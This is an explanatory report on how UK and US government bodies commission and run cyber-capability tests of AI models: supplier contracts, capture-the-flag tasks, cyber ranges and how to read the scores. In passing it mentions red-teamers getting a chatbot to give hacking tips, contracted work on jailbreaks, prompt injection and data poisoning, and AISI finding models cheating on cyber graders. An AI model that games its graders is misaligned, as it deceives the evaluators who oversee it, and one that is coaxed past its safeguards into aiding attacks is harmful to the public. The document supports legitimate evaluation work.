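# How governments and outside evaluators test the cyber capabilities of AI models

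## The parties and the terms

A cyber capability evaluation measures how much of a computer attack an AI model can carry out, such as finding a weakness in software, writing code to exploit it, and moving from the first machine into the rest of a network. The models are general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series. Their makers train them to write text and code, and a model that programs well is also useful to a hacker. The makers run their own tests, and since 2023 governments have run tests too, because ministers did not want to rely on what companies report about their own products.

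The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. By October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

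### One test, from task to result

A government may want to know whether a new model could break into a badly configured company server and copy a file from it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 essay by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute approaches such a question. AISI starts with a risk model, which is a detailed path from a capability to a real-world harm. It then needs a task that represents one part of that path. In this example, someone has to set up the server, add the weakness and check that a competent person can break in. AISI can give this work to its own engineers or pay an outside security firm. That firm is then a supplier, and it does not need to use the model being tested.

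One common test is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from hacking contests. The builder hides a string of characters, the flag, in the target system, and the model succeeds if it returns the string. AISI uses these tasks extensively, partly because software can check the flag and partly because the puzzles can range from easy to very hard. A cyber range is a simulated network, larger than a capture-the-flag task, on which the attacker must complete many steps, each of which makes the next possible. In May 2026 a New York Times report in The Indian Express described an AISI test of this kind, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

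AISI adds the finished task to its evaluation suite, which it runs on successive models so that results are comparable. It also tries the suite on human volunteers or existing models, since a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. AISI writes down its method and drafts the report before it receives the model, because the time between receiving a model and its planned release can be short, and it wants to avoid disputes about scoring rules during that period.

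The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, has to provide it to the evaluators. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing, and it matters because the company can still change the model's protections or delay the launch. AISI also tests models after release to see how they perform in use and to build a baseline for later models.

A language model on its own can only produce text, so evaluators put it inside an agent scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to real tools, returns the output, keeps a record of earlier steps and lets the model try again over many turns. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Each attempt also has a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write. An agent that runs out of budget at step 12 of a network attack might have reached step 20 with a larger one,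 so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

Safeguards also complicate testing. They make a released model refuse or block harmful requests, for example through training that teaches it to decline or a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. A test with safeguards on shows what a user of the released product could get, while a test with them off shows what the model is able to do. AISI wants to run both because, if it tested only the protected version, it could mistake a refusal for an inability and miss what the model could do once someone found a way around the safeguards.

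The length of testing depends on the results. In its 2024 essay, AISI estimated that a light, automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to a second round with manual work and some expert attackers, which takes another week or two, and a large jump in capability can justify several weeks more. AISI called this scheme an ideal still in progress, so it may not describe how every model was tested.

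AISI gives its results first to the developer. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on models and recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours' work. He told the New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's results inform its dealings with national security partners and foreign counterparts as well as with companies. AISI publishes some findings but keeps much of its other research private. It released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company held back from general release because of its hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

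A regulator, which would come last in this sequence, is a public body with legal power to demand information and impose conditions or penalties. AISI is not a regulator. It cannot block a release, and it does not certify models as safe. British regulators deal with AI according to where people use it, so they treat a bank's use of a model separately from a hospital's use of the same model. No regulator is responsible for acting on a bad cyber score alone. The developer may act on it, and ministers may press the developer to do so.

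### The same skill for attack and defence

A defender, who wants to secure a program, and an attacker, who wants to break in, both start by looking for flaws in it. Their work often stays the same for a while after they find one, because a defender may write a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. The defender then has to write a fix and get it onto every affected machine, while the attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated.

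AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took sites offline while they hurried to protect them, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In Britain, 32 government services went down temporarily. OpenAI's technology had found the flaws, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, and British officials then worked with OpenAI to contain the damage. On its face, finding the flaws helped defenders, but it also disrupted public services because everyone had to assume that attackers would soon know about the flaws too.

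A high score therefore shows that a model has a skill, but not who will use it. The British government plainly expects to use such skills for defence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find vulnerabilities in the country's critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-driven cyber defence, in the same package that gave AISI more money. Dual use also makes safeguards difficult, because a network administrator and an attacker may type the same question, and a model that refuses both denies the administrator legitimate help.

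### Four relations called partnership

Governments tend to call all the outsiders in this work partners, though the terms of the arrangements vary a good deal. The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, announced "partnerships" with a security consultancy and several non-profits in its first progress report in 2023. AISI now uses the same word for its dealings with Google DeepMind, whose parent company's models it tests.

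Under a paid contract, a government buys defined work, such as a set of tasks or a simulated network, from a supplier. The supplier can decline, but once it signs, it must deliver the work.

Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer lets an evaluator use a model, often before release, and no law stops the developer from offering less access next time. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the Taskforce "deep model access" on these terms in 2023. The terms had changed little three years later. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation, but the companies could refuse.

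In joint research, both sides contribute people or methods to a shared question, and neither pays the other for the work. On its website, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Governments also make such arrangements with each other. By 2024, AISI had a memorandum with its American counterpart and had begun setting up joint testing.

Where testing is a legal duty, a statute obliges the developer to hand over a model or information about it, and a regulator can punish a refusal. Britain has no such duty for cyber tests of AI models. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to imposing one.

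A company can have two of these relationships at once. Google DeepMind does research with AISI and is also part of a company whose products AISI examines. This does not necessarily compromise the work, but anyone reading about a "partnership" should find out who pays whom and whether the developer was free to refuse.

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK Prime Minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. The government was poorly placed to check this for itself, because in June of that year the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join.

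The Taskforce set out to change this, arguing that without a neutral third party the companies would be "marking their own homework". Eleven weeks after that low point, it claimed over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI. A combined total makes a small team sound more experienced, but the recruits did come from places such as DeepMind and Microsoft. Its expert advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency.

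The Taskforce's first partner for cyber was Trail of Bits, a security research and consulting firm. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of the code-writing model Codex at OpenAI, was to lead the work. The other first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. The Taskforce did not state whether it paid any of its partners, so it is unclear from the announcement which of the four relations the Taskforce had in mind.

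Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Within about a year it had published results for four large language models, carried out several pre-deployment tests and publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* presented the change as a shift towards crime and security. The shift was probably small for the cyber work, since the institute had already listed offensive cyber capability among its priorities.

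### What the National Cyber Security Centre adds

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that advises the UK on cyber threats and helps handle serious incidents. The government's 2025 factsheet says NCSC experts work closely with AISI to monitor developments, address threats and build resilience, but it does not detail how the two divide the work on individual tests.

In 2024 AISI noted that good risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. AISI's machine-learning researchers do not collect that information, but the NCSC can provide it as part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. The two organisations are also linked through Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, who used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer.

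The NCSC also deals with the consequences when a capability leaves the test environment. The officials who worked with OpenAI on the PHP flaws were NCSC staff, and the £70 million vulnerability centre will sit within the agency, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The NCSC also warns the operators of power, water and transport. It advised that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That advice rests on a judgement about attackers as well as models, so capture-the-flag tests alone could not settle whether it is right.

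### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is much the larger of the two government testers. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026, so the exact number is uncertain, though the order of magnitude is clear. Salaries below senior level go up to £145,000 a year, and many staff gave up far larger pay packages at AI companies. AISI also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, which its annual budget does not reflect.

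CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The report calls the centre tiny and mentions departures but gives no headcount, so staff sizes can only be compared roughly.

AISI's annual budget of £66 million (about $88 million) is roughly nine times CAISI's $10 million. Some published comparisons make the gap look wider. The New York Times compared CAISI's $10 million for one year with £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for AISI, a ratio of nearly fifty to one, but the £360 million is a total over several years. Mint's *AI oversight* more fairly compares the two annual budgets, and adds that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025.

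The British figure is about to rise. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI, for testing, research and technical standards. It did not say how many years the money covers, so nobody can yet calculate the new annual budget.

CAISI's position is less settled. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

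## What governments commission from outside suppliers

DSIT signed at least eight contracts with outside suppliers for AISI's cyber tests between January 2024 and July 2025. Public information about these contracts is mostly limited to short award notices on two government websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. A typical notice has the supplier's name, the price, the dates and a few lines about the work.

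| Supplier | Contract dates | Value | What DSIT bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | January to March 2024 | £128,770 | Research on safeguards and on measuring offensive cyber capability |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | February to April 2024 | £293,151 | Cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards, advice |
| Gray Swan | June to October 2024 | £440,000 | Capture-the-flag tasks, a simulated full attack, tests of agents' safeguards |
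| Pattern Labs | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,000 | A plan for evaluations, their design, advice |
| Rethink Priorities | December 2024 to September 2025 | £545,000 | Capture-the-flag tasks |
| Hack The Box | January to June 2025 | £590,500 | Cyber range: critical national infrastructure |
| SpecterOps | March to April 2025 | £999,600 | Cyber range: enterprise network |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Signed July 2025, no end date published | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities |

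The eight contracts add up to about £8.46 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's funding for a single year. Only part of that is for cyber tests, because the £5 million contract also covers autonomy (what a model can do without human direction), and three of the four 2024 contracts with Gray Swan and Pattern Labs include work on safeguards. Only the £545,000 capture-the-flag contract and the two range contracts, worth £2.14 million together, are clearly just for cyber tests.

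DSIT awarded the first two contracts on 15 January 2024 without a competition, probably to save time, as AISI was less than three months old. One was for eight weeks of work by Gray Swan, an AI security company from Pittsburgh (Contracts Finder, 2024). The other went to Pattern Labs, a US security firm that now trades as Irregular. DSIT first priced that contract at £195,434, then changed the end date and raised the price by half (amended Contracts Finder notice). For the later contracts, it used a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers from which a department can buy directly or after a short competition.

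The early contracts combined several kinds of work. Under its second contract, in the summer of 2024, Gray Swan had to write capture-the-flag tasks for particular skills and build a longer exercise that simulated a whole attack. The Contracts Finder notice also lists a set of tests of how easily an attacker can get an AI agent to bypass its safeguards. DSIT wanted the capture-the-flag tasks to be non-public, presumably because hacking puzzles and their solutions are widely available online and a model may have learned them in training.

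By December DSIT was buying capture-the-flag tasks and longer exercises separately. According to the Contracts Finder notice, it paid Rethink Priorities only for capture-the-flag tasks, each meant to test a single capability that an attacker would need. It bought the longer exercises from two other firms.

### What a supplier has to deliver with a range

DSIT gave Hack The Box and SpecterOps nearly identical instructions. Hack The Box, known for its online hacking exercises, was to simulate an attack on critical national infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2025). SpecterOps, an American security firm, was to simulate one on an enterprise network, the internal network of a large organisation, according to a second Contracts Finder notice. Each had to build realistic networks on which an AI agent could attempt an attack from start to finish. DSIT also listed what the firms had to supply with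 the networks. It did not publish its reasons, but most of them follow from how AISI runs its tests.

The environment had to be compatible with Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI released as open source in spring 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, repeat them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs, as AISI explained when it published more of its engineering methods in June 2026.

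Inspect runs outside the sandbox, an isolated environment, and sends the model's commands into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plugins that connect Inspect to different kinds of sandbox, from lightweight containers for simple tasks to full virtual machines for high-risk ones. A supplier therefore has to deliver a network that Inspect can send commands into. If the network ran only on the supplier's own platform, AISI would have to write new connecting code before it could test anything, and would depend on the supplier for every later run. The requirement also makes the network easier to share with other evaluators that use Inspect. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework for Inspect after a three-month trial.

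The supplier also had to specify tasks within the network, so that evaluators had an agreed way to measure an agent's progress. One task might be to obtain an administrator's password, and another to use that password on a second machine.

DSIT wanted a solver for each task, which is a worked solution that shows the task is possible. Without one, if the builder makes a mistake and the intended weakness isn't there, every model will fail and AISI could wrongly conclude that the attack is beyond all of them. This risk is greater on a range than on a single puzzle because one broken step blocks all the steps after it. AISI can also rerun the solver after moving or updating the environment. However, a solver shows only that one route works, and an agent may find a shortcut that the builder never intended.

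DSIT added that suppliers should not test the task details on any model with logging. Most commercial AI services keep some record of what users send. If a supplier pasted a task and its solution into such a service, the text could end up in the training data of a later model, which might then pass by remembering the answer. The developer's staff could also learn what AISI was about to test. The rule allows suppliers to use a model that they run on their own machines without keeping records, but it makes it harder to check whether a task is too easy, since the obvious way is to try it on the best models available. The rule also protects the task only while the supplier is building it. Once AISI runs the task on a model hosted by a developer, whether it stays secret depends on what that developer has agreed to record.

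The automated grader had to give details of how well the model did. If it gave only a pass or fail on a long cyber range, an agent that stopped at step 3 would get the same zero as one that stopped at step 30. AISI runs each model several times and reports the average number of steps completed. Grading those runs by hand would be slow, and two graders might disagree. But an automated grader that checks only whether the agent produced the flag will give full marks to one that cheated to get it. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

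Finally, DSIT asked for human baselines and an estimate of the expertise needed for each task. With these, a minister can judge whether a task that a model completed would have taken a student ten minutes or a specialist all day. Baselines are expensive because skilled people must be paid to attempt the tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrower cyber tasks. The rest have estimated times, and the six longest tasks have only a few human baselines between them. The wording of the range contracts seems to allow a similar mixture of measured and estimated times.

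DSIT told both suppliers, Hack The Box and SpecterOps, that they did not have to build an agent. Inspect makes this possible by keeping the model and its scaffold separate from the network they attack. This separation lets AISI use one scaffold on both ranges and replace it with a better one without commissioning the ranges again. It also makes the results easier to interpret. If each supplier had provided its own agent, a model might have done better on one range simply because the agent there was better. Suppliers can also work without access to unreleased models. AISI looked for scaffolds separately, and in November 2024 it offered to license them from outside builders under a bounty programme that also paid for new evaluations.

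### Which supplier built which range

AISI has published results from two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The first is the 32-step attack on a corporate network. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) says the company helped build it for AISI, and the range fits the description of the £999,600 contract for an enterprise network. DSIT listed the supplier for that contract as "SpecOpsInc", with an address in Seattle, but this is almost certainly SpecterOps.

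Hack The Box seems more likely than not to have built Cooling Tower, but this is a guess because the contract notice does not name a range. The company's contract was for infrastructure, the name "Cooling Tower" suggests a power station or factory, and AISI had exactly two ranges in May 2026, which fits two contracts. However, in a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanked SpecterOps for designing and building "the cyber ranges", in the plural, behind its research on multi-step attacks, and that research used both ranges. AISI has also described its ranges collectively as small, undefended enterprise networks, though that may just be loose wording.

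The prices are hard to compare. SpecterOps' contract cost about 70 per cent more than Hack The Box's but ran for seven weeks instead of six months. SpecterOps may have started from existing material, since it advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. The dates in the notice may also cover only part of the work. DSIT may have paid more for a larger range, but it did not publish the number of networks, machines or tasks in either contract.

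SpecterOps offers its ranges to AI companies as well as to governments. If a developer had practised on the same attack path that AISI uses, its model's score would be less informative. There is no evidence that this happened, but the notices do not cover who owns the finished scenarios or whether a supplier may resell them. The ban on testing with logged models would do little good if the supplier could later sell the range to a developer.

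### Two accounts of one Pattern Labs contract

The scope of the £459,000 contract with Pattern Labs is harder to determine because its two public descriptions hardly overlap. According to DSIT's Contracts Finder notice, Pattern Labs was to plan a comprehensive suite of evaluations for capabilities that would signal a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can do without AI. It then had to design sets of questions to test for these capabilities and justify its choices. It was also to advise DSIT on using these tests and give feedback on others. The notice mentions cyber only in its heading, and the contract's full title is *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*.

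The trade site PublicTechnology quoted the contract and described quite different work, in which Pattern Labs would attack AI systems themselves. The firm would write code for new attacks on models such as the one behind ChatGPT, develop defences against them, and run experiments to see how well both worked. Such attacks include prompt injection, which puts hostile instructions in the text a model reads, and data poisoning, which adds harmful examples to its training data. Pattern Labs would also compile requests that a model should refuse, and its team would meet an AISI researcher once a week.

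The contract PublicTechnology reported is very probably the one in DSIT's notice. Both accounts have a start date of 17 September 2024 and a value of just under £460,000. PublicTechnology reported a length of six months with a possible three-month extension, which matches the nine months covered by the dates in the notice.

The simplest explanation is that the contract covered two kinds of work and each account describes one. Pattern Labs' first contract and both of Gray Swan's combined cyber evaluation with safeguards. However, the schedule that PublicTechnology quoted leaves little room for a second kind of work, because it sets aside the first month for planning the attacks and the other five for carrying them out. DSIT may therefore have published a description of a different piece of work. If so, the £459,000 did not pay for any tests of cyber capability, and the remaining seven contracts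 total about £8 million.

### The £5 million research partner

Rethink Priorities, a think tank better known for research on animal welfare and charitable priorities than for cybersecurity, holds two contracts that make up about two-thirds of the money. The second is ten times the size of most of the others, but its notice, Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), is the vaguest about what DSIT was buying. It gives the purpose as high-quality research and evaluations to support decision-makers on AI security risks. It does not list deliverables, as was done for the ranges, so this looks like an arrangement under which AISI can ask for work as it needs it.

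DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, which suggests there is a real market for this work. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the marks, price for 20 per cent and social value, meaning the wider public benefit of a bid, for 10 per cent. DSIT invited bids through its approved list instead of advertising openly, so this was not a direct award, although DSIT classed it on the form as an award without a prior call for competition. DSIT first estimated the contract at £2.5 million but signed it at £5 million, and the notice gives no reason for the increase. It also did not publish an end date, so readers cannot work out the annual cost.

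It is also unclear who does the technical work, because neither of the Rethink Priorities notices names a team. DSIT recorded that the £5 million contract did not go to a group of companies, which rules out a joint bid but not subcontracting. The two contracts may involve different people, because DSIT listed a San Francisco address for the first and a UK company in Eastbourne for the second. Outsiders can at least look at the record of a security firm such as SpecterOps, but they can infer little from the supplier's name on these contracts about whether experienced attackers wrote the tasks.

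### A fund, a bounty and a framework

AISI wanted many more tests, and signing a separate contract for each set is slow. In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to administer a fund for buying evaluations from outside builders. According to DSIT's Contracts Finder notice, AISI hoped the fund would "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite. The contract was worth £2.3 million and ran for just over five months. DSIT did not give a breakdown, but the sum probably includes money for the builders, because it would be very high for administration alone. The fund was for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in general, and the notice also mentions research into models' refusals and into jailbreaks, which get around them. The fund is not in the table because the share that went to cyber is unknown.

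Two weeks after Smarter Society's contract began, AISI announced its bounty programme. It invited both individuals and organisations to submit ideas, and extended the deadline to 14 December because it received more interest than expected. The fund may have paid for the bounties, but this is a guess based on the dates. AISI was looking for tests of autonomous systems, not hacking.

DSIT also sought a partner to advise on the AI market and help AISI contract a series of evaluation builders, according to the award notice *AI Strategic Business Partner*. A copy of the notice on a tender-tracking site leaves the supplier blank and lists the value as £0, which is more likely to be a gap in the data than a sign that the service was free.

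In January 2025 DSIT proposed a more permanent arrangement, a framework under which the government would approve a group of suppliers and agree general terms with them once, then place individual orders as needed. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated its value at £19.5 million over three years. Cyber misuse was one of nine areas it covered, along with others such as chemistry and biology, persuasion, and criminal misuse. Suppliers would have to meet the government's basic cyber security standard and handle material marked as official and sensitive. DSIT planned to meet interested firms on 6 February and publish the tender in May, but said it was not obliged to go ahead.

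The framework does not seem to have replaced the old system that year. DSIT signed the £5 million Rethink Priorities contract in July 2025 as an order from its existing list of AI suppliers. In December it again used a dynamic purchasing system, this time for a £348,959 study of AI risks to infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2026). Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* shows that the contract went to RAND Europe. DSIT may have dropped the framework or only delayed it, but these purchases show that AISI could keep buying research without it.

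### How far the notices can be trusted

The notices are good evidence of which suppliers DSIT agreed to pay and how much, but they are less reliable on smaller points. DSIT misspelled Gray Swan as "Grey Swan" and Rethink Priorities as "Rethinks Priorities", and it filed the capture-the-flag contract under surveillance systems. It classed both Gray Swan and Pattern Labs as small or medium-sized businesses in one notice and not in another. The notice for Gray Swan's second contract came out on 8 August 2024 but lists an award date of 28 August, two months after the work began. Anyone searching the sites by name or category could easily miss a contract, so the table may well be incomplete.

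Some notices also appeared late. DSIT published the one for Rethink Priorities' capture-the-flag tasks ten months after the award and two days after the contract ended. The notice for the sourcing fund took almost a year to appear. The suppliers should have delivered these tests before the public could find out that the government was commissioning them.

The record ends at the contract award. DSIT did not state in the notices how many tasks it expected, and the record does not include whether AISI accepted the tasks or ever used them on a model. AISI publishes scores without listing the supplier of each task, so The Last Ones is the only case where a particular payment can be firmly linked to a particular result.

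### The American request

NIST, the parent body of AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, has looked for similar suppliers. It issued a "sources sought" notice, which US agencies use to find out who could do a job before deciding whether to offer a contract. OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought*, a trade-site summary, gives the reference number as CAW-AISI-0002. The "AISI" in that number probably stands for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's name until 2025, so the notice likely dates from before the change.

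Like DSIT, NIST wanted tasks based on real or realistic hacking work, with automated scoring and data on human performance, such as how long an expert takes. But a contractor could offer to do just one of the jobs on NIST's list, for just one of the capabilities NIST wanted to measure, whereas Hack The Box and SpecterOps each had to deliver a complete package.

The capabilities NIST listed also belong to an earlier stage of an attack. They include finding vulnerabilities in code, websites or networks, and writing working exploits for them. DSIT's ranges test whether an agent can chain steps together across a whole network. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, since finding an unknown flaw in a large program takes different skills from moving between badly configured machines. The British capture-the-flag contracts probably match NIST's list more closely than the ranges do.

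It is unclear whether NIST went on to sign a contract. A range at SpecterOps' price would use more than a tenth of CAISI's $10 million budget, so it would be cheaper for CAISI and AISI to share what they buy. AISI has already helped CAISI adopt the Inspect sandboxing tools, and in July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI could in principle run a task that a supplier built for AISI in Inspect with little extra work, if the British contract allows AISI to share it.

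## What cyber tasks and ranges measure

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as spotting a weakness in a web page, while its ranges test a whole attack. Neither directly shows how a model would do against a company with a security team.

### The narrow suite

AISI's narrow suite had 95 tasks when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and finding and exploiting software flaws. The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

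AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the kind of person who could solve them: a technical non-expert, an apprentice, a practitioner or an expert. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, while expert-level tasks typically require ten years or more. The tiers don't always match how hard a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, and that they easily complete others that humans find difficult.

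Each attempt is a pass or a fail. AISI gives each model several attempts at every task (five, for recent models) and reports the average success rate for each tier. This average doesn't distinguish between a model that always solves the same half of the tasks and one that solves every task on half of its attempts. Both score 50 per cent, but an attacker who can retry would solve many more tasks with the second model.

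The lower tiers no longer separate the best models. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent at practitioner level. The best models still differ on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6, GPT-5.4 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6.

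GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos is within the margin of error. All four scores are consistent with 105 attempts per model, which would be 21 expert tasks tried five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported a higher score for Mythos, 73 per cent, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI may have changed the tasks or repeated the runs in between, but either way Mythos's score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

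### Why AISI wanted ranges

Capture-the-flag tasks leave out much of what makes a real intrusion slow. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own experience, Ghanem (2025) lists the gaps. Most tasks run only on Linux servers, although someone attacking a company will usually encounter Windows. A task has a handful of machines at best, and every machine can reach all the others, so the agent can find the whole network with a quick scan. There are few false leads and hardly any security monitoring. Contest builders leave out mapping large networks and following false leads because players would find them boring. Ghanem thinks models probably get stuck on this kind of work.

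AISI looked at existing ranges before commissioning its own. Many are used to train human staff and tend to steer the player towards one weakness that the exercise is meant to teach. AISI chose to run full virtual machines on its own servers, which lets it use any operating system and put firewalls between parts of the network. It also wanted the pieces to fit together, so that a document on one machine might help the agent understand another part of the network, something that software for generating ranges automatically does badly.

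Long attacks are also hard because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If an agent has a 96 per cent chance of completing each step, and one failure ends the attempt, it will complete a 32-step attack only about 27 per cent of the time (0.96 to the power of 32). Real agents can go back and try something else, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it shows why an agent that rarely fails a single task can still fail most long attacks.

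### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The agent starts with a foothold in the network but no login details. It has to explore, find weaknesses, obtain credentials, use them to move to other machines and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which Folkerts and colleagues group into nine milestones. Their March 2026 paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's ranges.

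Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it can reach the controls. These seven steps have been harder for models than the 32 on The Last Ones, so a step doesn't represent the same amount of work on both ranges.

In April 2026 AISI published a comparison of nine models on The Last Ones, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 16. Mythos was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The comparison is uneven, because AISI ran some models ten times with the full token budget and others only five times, and gave the two oldest a tenth of that budget. This probably has little effect on the ranking at the top, since Mythos, Opus 4.6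 and GPT-5.4 all had ten full attempts.

Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, and so did GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Both got stuck in the IT section, so their failures are almost no evidence of whether the models could attack industrial equipment once they reached it.

Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. In its May post on the pace of progress, AISI gave the figure as three of ten, without explaining the change. AISI also reported in that post that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version of the model under the same name, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, the first complete attack on that range. A report that names only "Mythos Preview" could therefore refer to either of two versions with different results.

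### How little ten attempts settle

A model's success rate over ten attempts can be far from its true rate, the share it would complete if AISI could run it thousands of times. A 95 per cent exact interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. At the lower end, a model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and at the upper end, it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

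| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95 per cent exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first published result | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

The newer Mythos succeeded twice as often as the older one on The Last Ones, but the intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 37 per cent of the time. These twenty attempts cannot establish that the newer version is better, though it may well be, particularly as it also finished Cooling Tower.

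The average number of steps completed is often more informative because it also reflects the failed attempts. A single legitimate success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, whatever its true success rate. For a government deciding whether to worry, that may matter more than whether the rate is 20 or 50 per cent, since an attacker can run the model again.

More attempts at The Last Ones would narrow the interval for a model's success rate on that network, but they wouldn't show how well the model would do on a network with a different layout. To measure that, AISI needs more ranges, which cost far more than extra attempts.

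### From success rates to a time horizon

AISI converts its narrow-task results into a time horizon to track progress over several years. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model has the same small token budget.

AISI does not give its formula in the post, but the usual method is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted success rate between 0 and 100 per cent. The evaluator uses the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve is:

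ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = slope × log₂(H ÷ t)

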